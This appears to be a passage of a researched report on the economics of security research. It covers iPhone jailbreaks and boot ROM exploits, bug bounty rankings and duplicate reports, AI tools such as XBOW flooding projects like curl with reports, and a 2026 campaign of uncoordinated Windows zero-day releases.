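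HackerOne earns its money from bounties, so Rice had an interest in saying that they can compete with brokers. His argument is plausible for a researcher with a company to promote, but weaker for one working alone, who would need a lot of consulting work to make up $300,000. Part of that gap also pays for the extra labour of writing a working exploit, so the full $300,000 can't be treated as what a researcher gives up for a clear conscience or public credit.

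Rice also said that a bounty is meant to persuade a limited number of researchers to study one company's product rather than another's, not to make people do the right thing. On that view, Apple could pay less than Exodus as long as it paid enough to attract people who would never have sold to a broker.

Jailbreak developers gave up more than bounty hunters did. Anyone who put a new iOS exploit into a free jailbreak in 2016 gave up both the bounty and the chance to sell the exploit.

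### Why public jailbreaks declined

Jailbreakers were keeping exploits to themselves before Zerodium made its offer, so money alone may not explain why public jailbreaking ended. In 2014 Steven De Franco, who called himself iH8sn0w, announced an exploit for the iPhone 4S and other devices with the same generation of chip, but another hacker said it would never become public. De Franco pointed out that Apple could patch such exploits if people published them, according to IBTimes UK's *iH8sn0w announces new iBoot exploit*. Instead, he arranged for the devices' decryption keys to be published. The keys were useful to other researchers and suggested that he had the access he claimed.

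*tachy0n*, by the jailbreak developer Siguza (2025), gives a better account of the decline. In early 2020, a jailbreak developer called Pwn20wnd tested whether bugs that Apple had fixed had come back, and found one that had. Siguza wrote the exploit, and on 23 May they released it in a jailbreak called unc0ver, which worked on the newest version of iOS. A Google researcher identified the flaw within four hours and told Apple, which patched it nine days after the release.

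For those nine days, iPhones had an unpatched flaw that a public tool could exploit. But the flaw had been present since iOS 13.0, the previous autumn, and anyone who ran the same tests could have found it. After the patch, Apple added a test to make sure the bug didn't return a second time.

Siguza writes that releases of this kind were common a decade ago, had become extremely rare by 2020 and never happened again. With iOS 14, later that year, Apple began to block the techniques attackers used to exploit bugs, as well as fixing individual bugs. A good technique soon became worth more than a new bug, and researchers largely stopped sharing what they knew. Siguza thinks that public knowledge of iOS security had nearly matched private knowledge until then. By May 2025 there was no public exploit for the core of iOS 17 or iOS 18, although Apple was still reporting flaws that attackers had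 used.

In effect, Apple made exploitation techniques scarce, as boot ROM flaws had always been. Before iOS 14, developers who published an exploit lost the bug but could reuse most of the method, whereas afterwards they were likely to lose the method too.

The timing suggests that this change mattered more than the first large offers. Zerodium offered a million dollars in 2015, and people still released a jailbreak for the current iOS in 2020. But such releases had already become rare, so brokers may have drawn some researchers away. The two causes also reinforce each other, because an exploit that takes longer to develop sells for more. When Siguza was absent for a long time, people wondered whether somebody had "bought my silence", but Siguza's explanation was that "Life just got in the way."

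### checkm8 and its users

Researchers published some valuable exploits despite the money available for keeping them private. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a boot ROM exploit for iPhones sold over most of the decade, from the 4S through the X (MacRumors, *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S Through iPhone X*, 2019). The security company Trail of Bits noted in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that Apple had already fixed the flaw in the iPhone XS, XR and 11. Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8, but Trail of Bits doubted that it would redesign the older chips, since it hadn't released a corrected iPhone 4 after the previous boot ROM exploit.

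Jailbreakers lost very little by publishing checkm8, because they could not have saved it for a future iPhone. The same is true of the two other boot ROM exploits discussed here, usbliter8, which a company published in June 2026, and limera1n. Together the three cover every iPhone Apple introduced from 2009 to 2019.

| Exploit | Published | iPhones affected | Closed in newer boot ROMs before publication? |
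|---|---|---|---|
| limera1n | October 2010 | 3GS and 4 | Yes, in code from March 2010 that first went on sale in 2011 |
| checkm8 | September 2019 | 4S to X | Yes, in phones on sale since 2018 |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | XS, XR and 11 | Yes, the flaw affects only chips from 2018 and 2019 |

Three cases are a small sample, and Hotz could only guess that Apple had fixed the flaw he exploited. Still, they suggest that people are more willing to give away a boot ROM exploit once it won't work on new phones. The exploit may also sell for less by then. Checkm8 required a cable and physical access to the phone, so it was no use to a buyer who wanted to spy on people remotely.

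Checkm8 was an exploit, not a finished jailbreak, so someone with no jailbreaking experience would at first have found it "extremely difficult" to use, according to a passage quoted in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019). It was also tethered, so the owner had to connect the phone to a computer and run the exploit again after every restart. Trail of Bits expected hobbyists to work together on one large project that would install alternative app stores. They did so in a jailbreak called checkra1n, which Siguza was working on by early 2020.

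The checkm8 exploit gave researchers a way to inspect and alter iPhones, and Apple could not remove it with an update. Trail of Bits called the prospect of a shared jailbreak a boon to researchers.

Police forensic companies had an obvious use for checkm8 as well, since they work on seized phones that they can connect to a computer. Trail of Bits said it would not be surprised if Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction equipment to police, had already used the same flaw. Cellebrite would also have needed a second exploit to defeat the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the keys to the owner's data. A thief using checkm8 on a stolen, locked phone would have needed one too.

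### A forensic company sues over usbliter8

The dispute over usbliter8 shows more clearly what forensic companies think such exploits are worth. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door to an iPhone jailbreak* (Belic, 2026) describes Paradigm Shift, which published the exploit on 18 June 2026, as a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to government agencies. The company reported the flaw to Apple first and agreed the timing of publication. It released a proof of concept, not a jailbreak (iClarified, 2026).

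Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-extraction tools to police, sued the following month. It alleges that a former engineer worked there on "in substance, the same capability" until November 2024 and later joined Paradigm Shift, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026). Magnet wants compensation, the removal of the publication and an order barring further use of what it regards as its trade secrets. A judge ordered the exploit taken offline before the end of July, as Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. By then it had been public for about a month, so anyone interested could have copied it.

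If Magnet is right about the exploit, at least one company knew how to attack these phones 19 months before the public did. In that case, owners of an iPhone XS, XR or 11 were already vulnerable to Magnet's customers, and they learned from its publication that a newer phone would be safer. Publication also gave everyone else a starting point for attacks through a flaw that cannot be patched.

Paradigm Shift's decision to publish looks odd for a company that sells exploits. It may have wanted to advertise its skill to customers and recruits, and phones from 2018 and 2019 were becoming less valuable targets. If a competitor was selling access through the same flaw, publication would also have made that competitor's product less exclusive. To outsiders, a company competing for sales in this way can look like one racing for credit.

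### What the law lets owners do

In the United States, owners have been allowed to jailbreak their phones since July 2010, about ten weeks before limera1n was released. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software on an iPhone. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban.

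The exemption for phones lets owners bypass the locks to run lawfully obtained apps or remove unwanted software. The Librarian extended it to tablets in 2015 and last renewed it in October 2024. It doesn't permit copying paid apps, and it doesn't stop Apple from fixing the flaws that jailbreaks rely on.

The exemption protects owners who run jailbreaks more than developers who publish them, because the act separately bans distributing tools that bypass locks and the Librarian cannot make exceptions to that ban. The exemption is also no defence against a claim like Magnet's, which concerns trade secrets, not copyright.

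### Public jailbreaks in 2026

Very few jailbreaks work on recent iPhones. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that the first public jailbreak for iOS 26 came out on 7 August 2026, 326 days after the operating system. The developer Lars Fröder released it as part of a tool called Dopamine. It works only on the first two versions of iOS 26, and only on devices with chips from 2018 and 2019. Apple released iOS 27 five weeks after the jailbreak came out. Dopamine was more useful to people who had avoided updates for years, because it added support for all devices running iOS 16.5.1 to 17.3.1.

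Fewer people may want a jailbreak now. In *La renaissance du jailbreak*, Bada (2026) asked who still needs one now that European Union rules have partly opened the iPhone. Those rules require Apple to allow rival app stores, and access to such stores used to be a main reason for jailbreaking. In the most popular comment under the MacRumors report, a reader asked whether people were still doing it. A smaller audience would mean less recognition for a developer who gives a tool away.

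New iPhones still attract people who want to show they can break them. In October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated an untethered jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at Hexacon, a hacking conference in Paris. It was the first such jailbreak shown on current Apple hardware since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) reported that Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo later that month, within hours of its launch.

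In 2010 Hotz had to release limera1n to the public to win his race, which also gave a copy to Apple and any attacker. Calif got its headlines by showing a modified phone, but released no tool that Duo owners could use to modify their own.

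## Bug bounty platforms, rankings and duplicate reports

Far more researchers compete on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd than ever jailbreak a new iPhone on a conference stage. These platforms run reporting programmes for many companies and score every participant. The rankings are public, but most of the race to report bugs first takes place in private reports.

### How a report becomes rank

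A hunter on HackerOne files a private report with one company's programme. In some programmes, a HackerOne analyst first checks any report that looks invalid, according to HackerOne's *Report States*. The company then triages the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. If the report passes, the company fixes the flaw, marks the report as resolved and pays any bounty only to the first person who reported the flaw.

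Each outcome changes the hunter's reputation, a score that starts at 100. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the values.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was not yet public | +2 |
| Duplicate filed after the company had resolved the original | 0 |
| Informative, with nothing to fix | 0 |
| Not applicable, or a duplicate of a report already public | −5 |
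| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty, depending on its size | +10, +15, +25 or +50 |

If a programme's bounties average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $600, a $1,700 bounty is more than one standard deviation above the average and earns the researcher 50 points, plus 7 for the resolved report. Someone who reports the same flaw an hour later gets 2 points and no money, and would need 29 such duplicate reports to catch up on points.

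HackerOne awards points by comparing each bounty with the programme's own average, so a $500 bounty from a programme that usually pays $200 can earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays $10,000. Anyone with access to the records could test for status competition by checking whether hunters near the top of a ranking choose programmes that offer more points or more money.

HackerOne also calculates two averages, described in its *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average number of points per report and measures accuracy. Impact is the average number of points per bounty and measures severity. In the platform's example, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and Bob only 2.09, because more of Alice's reports were valid. Each hunter sees a percentile rank for both averages. These ranks create status competition in the strict sense, because they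 measure hunters against each other. The leaderboards rank hunters by the reputation they gain over a period, which favours people who file many reports.

Rank also has practical value. A high reputation brings invitations to private programmes, where fewer rivals make it easier to be the first to report a bug. A low reputation limits how many reports a hunter may file. Early success therefore makes later success more likely, a pattern that Merton found among scientists and called the Matthew effect.

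Minimum score requirements can make it harder for beginners to submit reports. The team behind Node.js, software that runs many websites, began requiring a score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne's Signal measure after a rise in poor reports, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Since February 2026, newcomers with no Signal have had to contact the team through a chat channel instead. HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, and duplicates don't affect it, so a beginner who keeps finding real flaws slightly too late may never qualify. Intigriti, a rival platform, is more lenient, giving points for duplicates of valid reports and never deducting any for mistakes.

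### The race to report first

Duplicates make up 30–40% of submissions, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), which notes that hunters may spend weeks on a flaw that somebody else gets paid for. Hunters respond by rushing to new programmes, where nobody has yet reported the easy flaws. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) describes earlier research which found that hunters joined Bugcrowd faster than companies offered work during the pandemic, so duplicates rose and the expected reward for a valid report fell.

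The first-reporter rule solves one problem from the publish-or-wait model. A hunter's claim to the bounty dates from the private report, so the hunter can wait for a fix without losing the money to a later finder. But the rule also makes hunters race to file that report, and a rival may file first while a hunter is still confirming a flaw or writing it up clearly. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) criticises the rule for discouraging detailed reports, and points out that ordinary bug trackers welcome a second person who can reproduce a fault.

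The public rarely learns that there was a race to find a flaw. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the OpenSSL encryption software for about two years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only Mehta, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock*, so anyone relying on that page would think only he had found it.

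Most hunters earn little. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* reports 450,000 registered hackers on HackerOne and more than $62 million in bounties, an average of about $138 per account over the platform's history. Many of those accounts have probably never filed a report, but even if only one in ten had earned anything, those hunters would have averaged about $1,400. In the Google programme that Wang and colleagues studied, researchers reported only about two bugs each in two years. These averages don't show how much of the money goes to the top few, but a hunter who makes a living from bounties must be far above them.

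### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery, and their results differ widely.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They divided those years into equal intervals, counted how many of the flaws outsiders had made public by the end of each interval, and removed those flaws before starting the next. Herr and colleagues instead searched the records of four software projects for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported.

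| Study | Flaws or exploits | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over one year | 5.76% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over 14 years | about 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome (1,798 flaws) | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox (472) | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android (352) | 21.9% |
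| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL (57) | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | All four projects (2,679) | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues first estimated a duplicate rate of 15–20%, then lowered it after finding that some duplicates in the Chrome data came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. Even the corrected rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. The OpenSSL data doesn't count Heartbleed as a duplicate.

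The lower figures from Ablon and Bogart have a larger blind spot, because a second discovery counted only if it became public. If two governments secretly held the same exploit, that would look like no overlap. The yearly figure also understates the risk to a new exploit. Ablon and Bogart tracked 127 exploits from first discovery, and they estimate that outsiders find a quarter within about 18 months. The yearly figure is lower, probably in part because it covers a whole stockpile, including exploits that had already survived for years.

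Some of the difference is real, though. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods. Duplicate rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

These rates are shares of flaws, while the 30–40% duplicate rate on bounty platforms is a share of reports, so the two can't be compared directly. If 13 of 100 flaws each have one duplicate report, 13 of the 113 reports are duplicates, or about 12%. The much higher rate on platforms suggests that hunters there concentrate on the easier flaws.

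Rediscovery rates matter most to anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. A government can keep a flaw for spying at little risk to its own citizens if nobody else is likely to find it. But if one in five flaws will be found again within months, keeping them secret leaves those citizens open to other attackers.

The rates also help show when a finder should worry about being scooped. In the publish-or-wait model, a finder whose credit is worth 10 and whose expected bounty is worth 5 should wait if the chance that no rival publishes first is above 67%. Even Android flaws meet that threshold, because 78% had no second report after six months. A finder who values the credit at 100 needs a 95% chance, and Chrome flaws fall short of it, since about 7% had a second report within a month. The 0.87% rate from Ablon and Bogart would justify waiting in both cases. But the Android and Chrome figures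 overstate the danger, because a rival who reports privately hasn't published anything.

### XBOW reaches the top

Both studies predate AI systems that can find flaws by themselves. In June 2025 one such system, XBOW, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, according to *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025). By August it was first in the world, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

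XBOW's ranking owed a lot to the volume of its reports. By the company's own count, its system filed nearly 1,060. Companies had resolved 130 of them and accepted another 303 but not yet fixed the flaws. They marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as informative, and most of the rest were still pending. At seven points each, the 433 accepted reports would be worth about 3,000 points, not counting any points added for bounties, although some programmes don't award points.

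XBOW had people review the reports before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. It also used conventional programs to confirm each flaw, rather than letting a language model judge its own finds. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, said there were "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

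After XBOW overtook human hunters to rank first in the world, the company announced that it would concentrate on selling the system to customers. It had used the ranking as an advertisement, and a very good one, because HackerOne and the companies that judged the reports had no stake in XBOW's sales.

### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Other people used language models without checking the results. Curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received many detailed reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

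At first this seemed to work. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that reports had dropped substantially by late February, though curl's move from HackerOne to GitHub may also have put some people off. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports. Reports then came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and this time most were good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, roughly the level before AI. Nearly every report showed signs of AI help, and some duplicates matched too closely for two people to have written them independently.

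Good reports were harder for the curl team to handle than bad ones because the team couldn't dismiss them. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

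Curl received more reports after it stopped paying for them, perhaps because people could still get their names on vulnerabilities in one of the world's most widely used programs. Stenberg complains that reporters are "super eager to treat every minor discrepancy as a vulnerability", which makes sense if they want credit, since an ordinary bug earns no CVE number. Curl can refuse to issue one, but the reporter can appeal and another body may issue it.

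But AI tools also became much better during those months, so each report took less effort, and even a small reward of any kind may have been enough to motivate one. Some reporters were probably advertising their tools, and others may just have wanted to help. The end of the bounty shows that reports don't depend on payment when flaws are easy to find, but it doesn't show how much recognition mattered compared with those other motives.

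### Whether to keep shared discoveries secret

Coordinated disclosure makes most sense when only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw. In April 2026, members of oss-security, a mailing list for open-source maintainers, debated whether they could still assume this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who handles reports for several large projects, considered publishing reports on arrival when other people were probably finding the same bugs with the same AI service. Stanley argued that the volume of private reports was already causing accidental leaks, that developers were pasting secret details into public AI services to get help, and that publication would let more people work on a fix.

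Colleagues gave Stanley three reasons to keep the existing system. Some AI companies promise customers that a model won't learn from their data. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the projects' 90-day limit on secrecy. And AI services are slow and expensive, so it's misleading to say anybody can easily repeat a discovery.

The first two replies concern leaks through the model, but the main worry is that two people can point the same tool at the same code and get the same result without any leak. Only the point about cost addresses this, and curl's near-identical duplicates suggest that cost is not much of a barrier. Stanley nevertheless decided only to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary secrecy. Another member, Lucas Holt, wanted anyone who went public to also supply a patch rather than "drop work on a random person because you got to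 find it first".

Curl went further in October. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start and keep only serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below the serious level. Stenberg accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but hoped more people would help check the fixes. He wrote that people use AI to search for mistakes in a fix as soon as curl publishes it. Project Zero had exploited a mistake of this kind in the Stagefright patch in 2015.

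When reports are public, everyone can see who reported a flaw first, and a second hunter can find out that it has already been reported before wasting weeks on it. Hunters still have to hurry to be first, but they can now get noticed before the flaw is fixed.

A scan by one organisation can pre-empt many races to report a bug first. After curl signed up for Anthropic's scanning service, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thought that other people with AI tools would probably have reported them separately otherwise. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

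### Hacktron's $6,500 bounty

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron reached the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees by combining a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's help forum with a weakness in its sign-in system. Those accounts gave access to OpenAI's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) includes a timeline.

They filed a report through Bugcrowd on the morning of 25 July, a few hours after breaking into the forum. That afternoon they updated it with proof of how far their access went, a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's code, and then stopped testing. Filing early and adding evidence later makes sense when only the first reporter gets paid, but a researcher worried about users would do the same. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report.

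On 1 September OpenAI paid $6,500. It said the award covered only the weakness on its own side because the forum, which another company hosted, was outside the bounty's rules. OpenAI's top reward had been $100,000 since March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had paid someone else the same amount, $6,500, within about a day of starting the programme in 2023, when the limit was $20,000.

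Hacktron published its detailed account on 13 September. The post names the three researchers and offers help to companies that use the same image software, and its page has a button for booking a product demonstration. The post could easily be worth more than the $6,500 bounty. If each new customer brought $20,000 in profit, the post would match the bounty by adding about a third of a customer on average. If OpenAI had offered $100,000 in exchange for silence, Hacktron would have needed five extra customers to justify refusing.

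Hacktron took the money and then published, so it didn't have to choose between money and recognition, and the case is weak evidence that researchers prefer recognition. It isn't good evidence of rivalry either, because the researchers waited for fixes, thanked OpenAI for its fast response and disputed nobody's credit. The post looks mainly like advertising, although the three may well have enjoyed the attention.

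In November OpenAI raised its rewards. Exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, and the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's bounty was about two months old.

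### Bounties or better tools

Higher rewards may not be the best way to protect users. In 2015 Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, worked with researchers at MIT and Harvard to model the trade in zero-days and find out how defenders could best reduce the stock of flaws that attackers hold in secret. They used a system-dynamics model, which represents a market as stocks and the flows that increase or reduce them.

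The benefit of fixing flaws depends on how much defenders' discoveries overlap with attackers'. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers secretly hold 100 of them. If defenders find and fix 50 at random, they will remove about five of the attackers' 100. If the program has 10,000 flaws, they will usually remove one or none. But if defenders learn to search where attackers search, so that half the flaws they find are ones attackers already hold, 50 fixes will remove 25.

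HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that bounties for individual bugs worked best on less mature software, while paying for better bug-finding tools reduced attackers' stock of vulnerabilities more efficiently. Lemos (2015) wrote in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* that bounties mainly removed the easy flaws. Moussouris argued that defenders couldn't simply outbid attackers, because if companies paid six figures for every bug, developers would leave their jobs to hunt for bugs and nobody would be left to fix them.

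Facebook funded the research, and HackerOne used the announcement to launch a bounty for tools. But HackerOne mainly sold bounty programmes, so a finding that bounties have limits didn't obviously serve its interests. A more serious problem is that a model's results depend on its assumptions. Gal-Or and colleagues used a game-theoretic model and found that higher bounties make hunters work harder, which makes them more likely to find severe flaws before criminals do. High-value reports increased after Google tripled its top rewards, which also suggests that money can direct people towards harder flaws.

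Tools for finding flaws may not reach the most dangerous exploits. Moussouris herself told Lemos that the best attackers rely on their knowledge of a target and use few tools, so such tools would have little effect on rich intelligence agencies. A tool that finds different flaws from the ones these agencies hold would remove little from their stock, however many it found.

By 2026 defenders had far better tools. Anthropic's scanner found many real defects in curl, one of the most heavily inspected programs in the world, but all five confirmed vulnerabilities were minor. Stenberg points out that attackers can run similar tools. Although curl pays no bounties, it now has too few people to deal with the bugs, which is close to what Moussouris feared high bounties would cause. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a single report takes hours or days,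 and that the reports rarely include a fix.

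## A researcher's campaign of Windows exploit releases in 2026

Between April and November 2026, a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse released at least 18 exploits, 14 of them for Microsoft products. He published the Windows exploits without warning Microsoft. In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee.

At least half of the exploits let a program with an ordinary user's rights gain more control over the computer, often full control. To use one, an attacker must already be running a program on the machine, perhaps because somebody opened a malicious attachment. Many of them involve Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Two others, YellowKey and FastUnlock, require physical access to the computer.

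### Eighteen releases in under eight months

Naceri published the first exploit, BlueHammer, on 2 April, according to *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026). *Identität des Sicherheitsforschers Nightmare Eclipse gelüftet?* (Born, 2026) reports that in a message to Microsoft he refused to explain how it worked and told the company's "geniuses" to find out for themselves. He released RedSun and UnDefend later that month and three more exploits in May.

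From June, several releases coincided with Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of each month, when Microsoft publishes most of its fixes. *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) reports that RoguePlanet came out hours after the June update, which had a record 200 fixes. GreatXML followed three days after that update, according to *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks* (Ferreira, 2026). Naceri announced the July release well in advance, warning Microsoft that he would "make sure your bones are shattered that day". He posted LegacyHive about 30 minutes after the July update, according to *Nightmare Eclipse récidive* (Clubic, 2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counts the August release, ShieldBreak, as his tenth.

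He then published exploits for four other companies' products. The security company Cyderes dates them to between 29 August and 3 September and says he coordinated none of them with the companies. On 8 September he released another Microsoft exploit, ShieldCrash, which bypassed the patch for ShieldBreak. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security headlines, has a 22 September listing for news of BigDiskBuster, which blocks Defender's updates. SignDrop followed in November, and then FastUnlock. *New Unpatched Windows 0-Day FastUnlock Lets Someone Holding a Locked PC Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes FastUnlock as a way to start programs on a locked computer without signing in.

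| Date in 2026 | Releases | Product | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | BlueHammer, RedSun, UnDefend | Microsoft Defender | 3 |
| May | YellowKey, GreenPlasma, MiniPlasma | Windows, including its BitLocker disk encryption | 6 |
| June | RoguePlanet, GreatXML | Windows, including Defender | 8 |
| 14 July | LegacyHive | Windows | 9 |
| By 13 August | ShieldBreak | Microsoft Defender | 10 |
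| 29 August to 3 September | HardBreacher, PrettyPrague, FalconFlank, GreenSection | Kaspersky, Avast, CrowdStrike and Nvidia software | 14 |
| 8 September | ShieldCrash | Microsoft Defender | 15 |
| By 22 September | BigDiskBuster | Microsoft Defender | 16 |
| 10 November | SignDrop | Windows, with Defender's help | 17 |
| 19 November | FastUnlock | Windows lock screen | 18 |

Published totals vary. In mid-September, WinFuture's *Ex-MS-Angestellter aus Deutschland* (2026) put the total at about 14, one fewer than the table shows for that date. Burnel counted ten Windows exploits because his list leaves out GreatXML.

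### Attacks and fixes

Attackers used at least three of the exploits, BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend, in real intrusions, according to Microsoft advisories cited in The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*. All three were also in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The Record reported this in late May, so the first attacks came at most eight weeks after BlueHammer's release. It did not identify the attackers. CISA gave Windows administrators until 3 June to patch the Defender flaws, according to a headline cited by the security company Aviatrix.

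In mid-September CISA's catalogue still contained only three of the flaws on Burnel's list. The later exploits may have been less useful to criminals. YellowKey can't be used to attack over the internet, and SignDrop works on few computers. Will Dormann, a researcher who reproduced SignDrop, found that only one of his many machines met its requirements, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026). Microsoft had no evidence that anyone was using SignDrop in attacks. Attacks can go unnoticed, however, so attackers may have used more than three of the flaws.

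Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* overstates the danger of exploits that only help someone already inside a network when it warns that releasing exploits like these gives the whole internet an "immediate and unauthenticated pass into corporate networks". Such exploits are still useful to a ransomware gang, which often needs to disable the antivirus program and take full control of a computer before it can do much damage.

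The releases got flaws fixed quickly. Microsoft had patched the three April flaws by late May. It fixed YellowKey and GreenPlasma in the June update, less than six weeks after their release, according to iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*. Flaws that ZDI reported privately to vendors have recently taken a median of 148 days to fix. The comparison is rough, since ZDI deals with many vendors and Microsoft may fix its most serious flaws faster, but a public exploit gives a vendor a reason to hurry.

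Hurrying can also produce bad patches. Microsoft had a fix for ShieldBreak by 19 August, about a week after the exploit was released. Headlines that day suggest that Defender's scans then stopped working for some users, and three weeks later ShieldCrash bypassed the fix. Slower patches can fail too. MiniPlasma bypasses a patch for a flaw that received its CVE number in 2020. Kaspersky was the fastest vendor, fixing HardBreacher on 31 August, according to Expert Insights' *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Three Zero-Days In A Week, Two In Security Software* (2026). By Cyderes' dates, that was at most two days after the release.

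Defenders can sometimes protect themselves before a patch exists. The security company ThreatLocker tested FastUnlock on the day it came out and confirmed that it worked, though only in an account with limited rights. The Hacker News recommended that owners of sensitive machines set a startup PIN and shut down any machine they leave unattended. Home users who don't follow security news probably never heard this advice.

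### Naceri's complaints

Under his pseudonym, Naceri accused Microsoft of deleting the account he used to report flaws, withholding bounties and removing his name from at least one advisory. "I got zero pennies," he wrote. In March, before the first release, he had complained that "someone violated our agreement and left me homeless with nothing", according to *Microsoft patches 0-day disclosed by researcher it feuded with*.

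Nobody outside the dispute had verified these claims when The Record reported them. Microsoft did not answer when a reporter asked whether it had closed the account, according to The Register's *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump*. Born writes that Naceri reported a flaw and was told it didn't qualify for a bounty, which would be a common disagreement about bounty rules.

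Computer Weekly notes that Microsoft credits BlueHammer to two other researchers. This could be a snub to Naceri, but vendors usually credit the people who report a flaw to them, and those two may have found it independently. If so, Naceri lost the credit just as a bounty hunter does when filing a duplicate.

In September, Naceri gave a different account of the dispute. He said he was working in Germany for the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws, when the company told him in September 2024 that it was dismissing him. Burnel quotes an email in which a vice president wrote that the security team was concerned Naceri had shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. Naceri says nobody told him who the outsiders were or when he had allegedly shared it.

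By his account, he turned down €55,000 plus a year's salary because Microsoft would not help him stay in Germany, where he was a few months short of permanent residence. He sued for unfair dismissal in Cologne, spent more than $200,000 and won almost nothing. He now thinks turning down the offer was a mistake. Microsoft had not responded publicly when Burnel and WinFuture reported his story.

"They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties," he said. He described the releases as a protest against his own dismissal and on behalf of other employees whom Microsoft had laid off without explanation.

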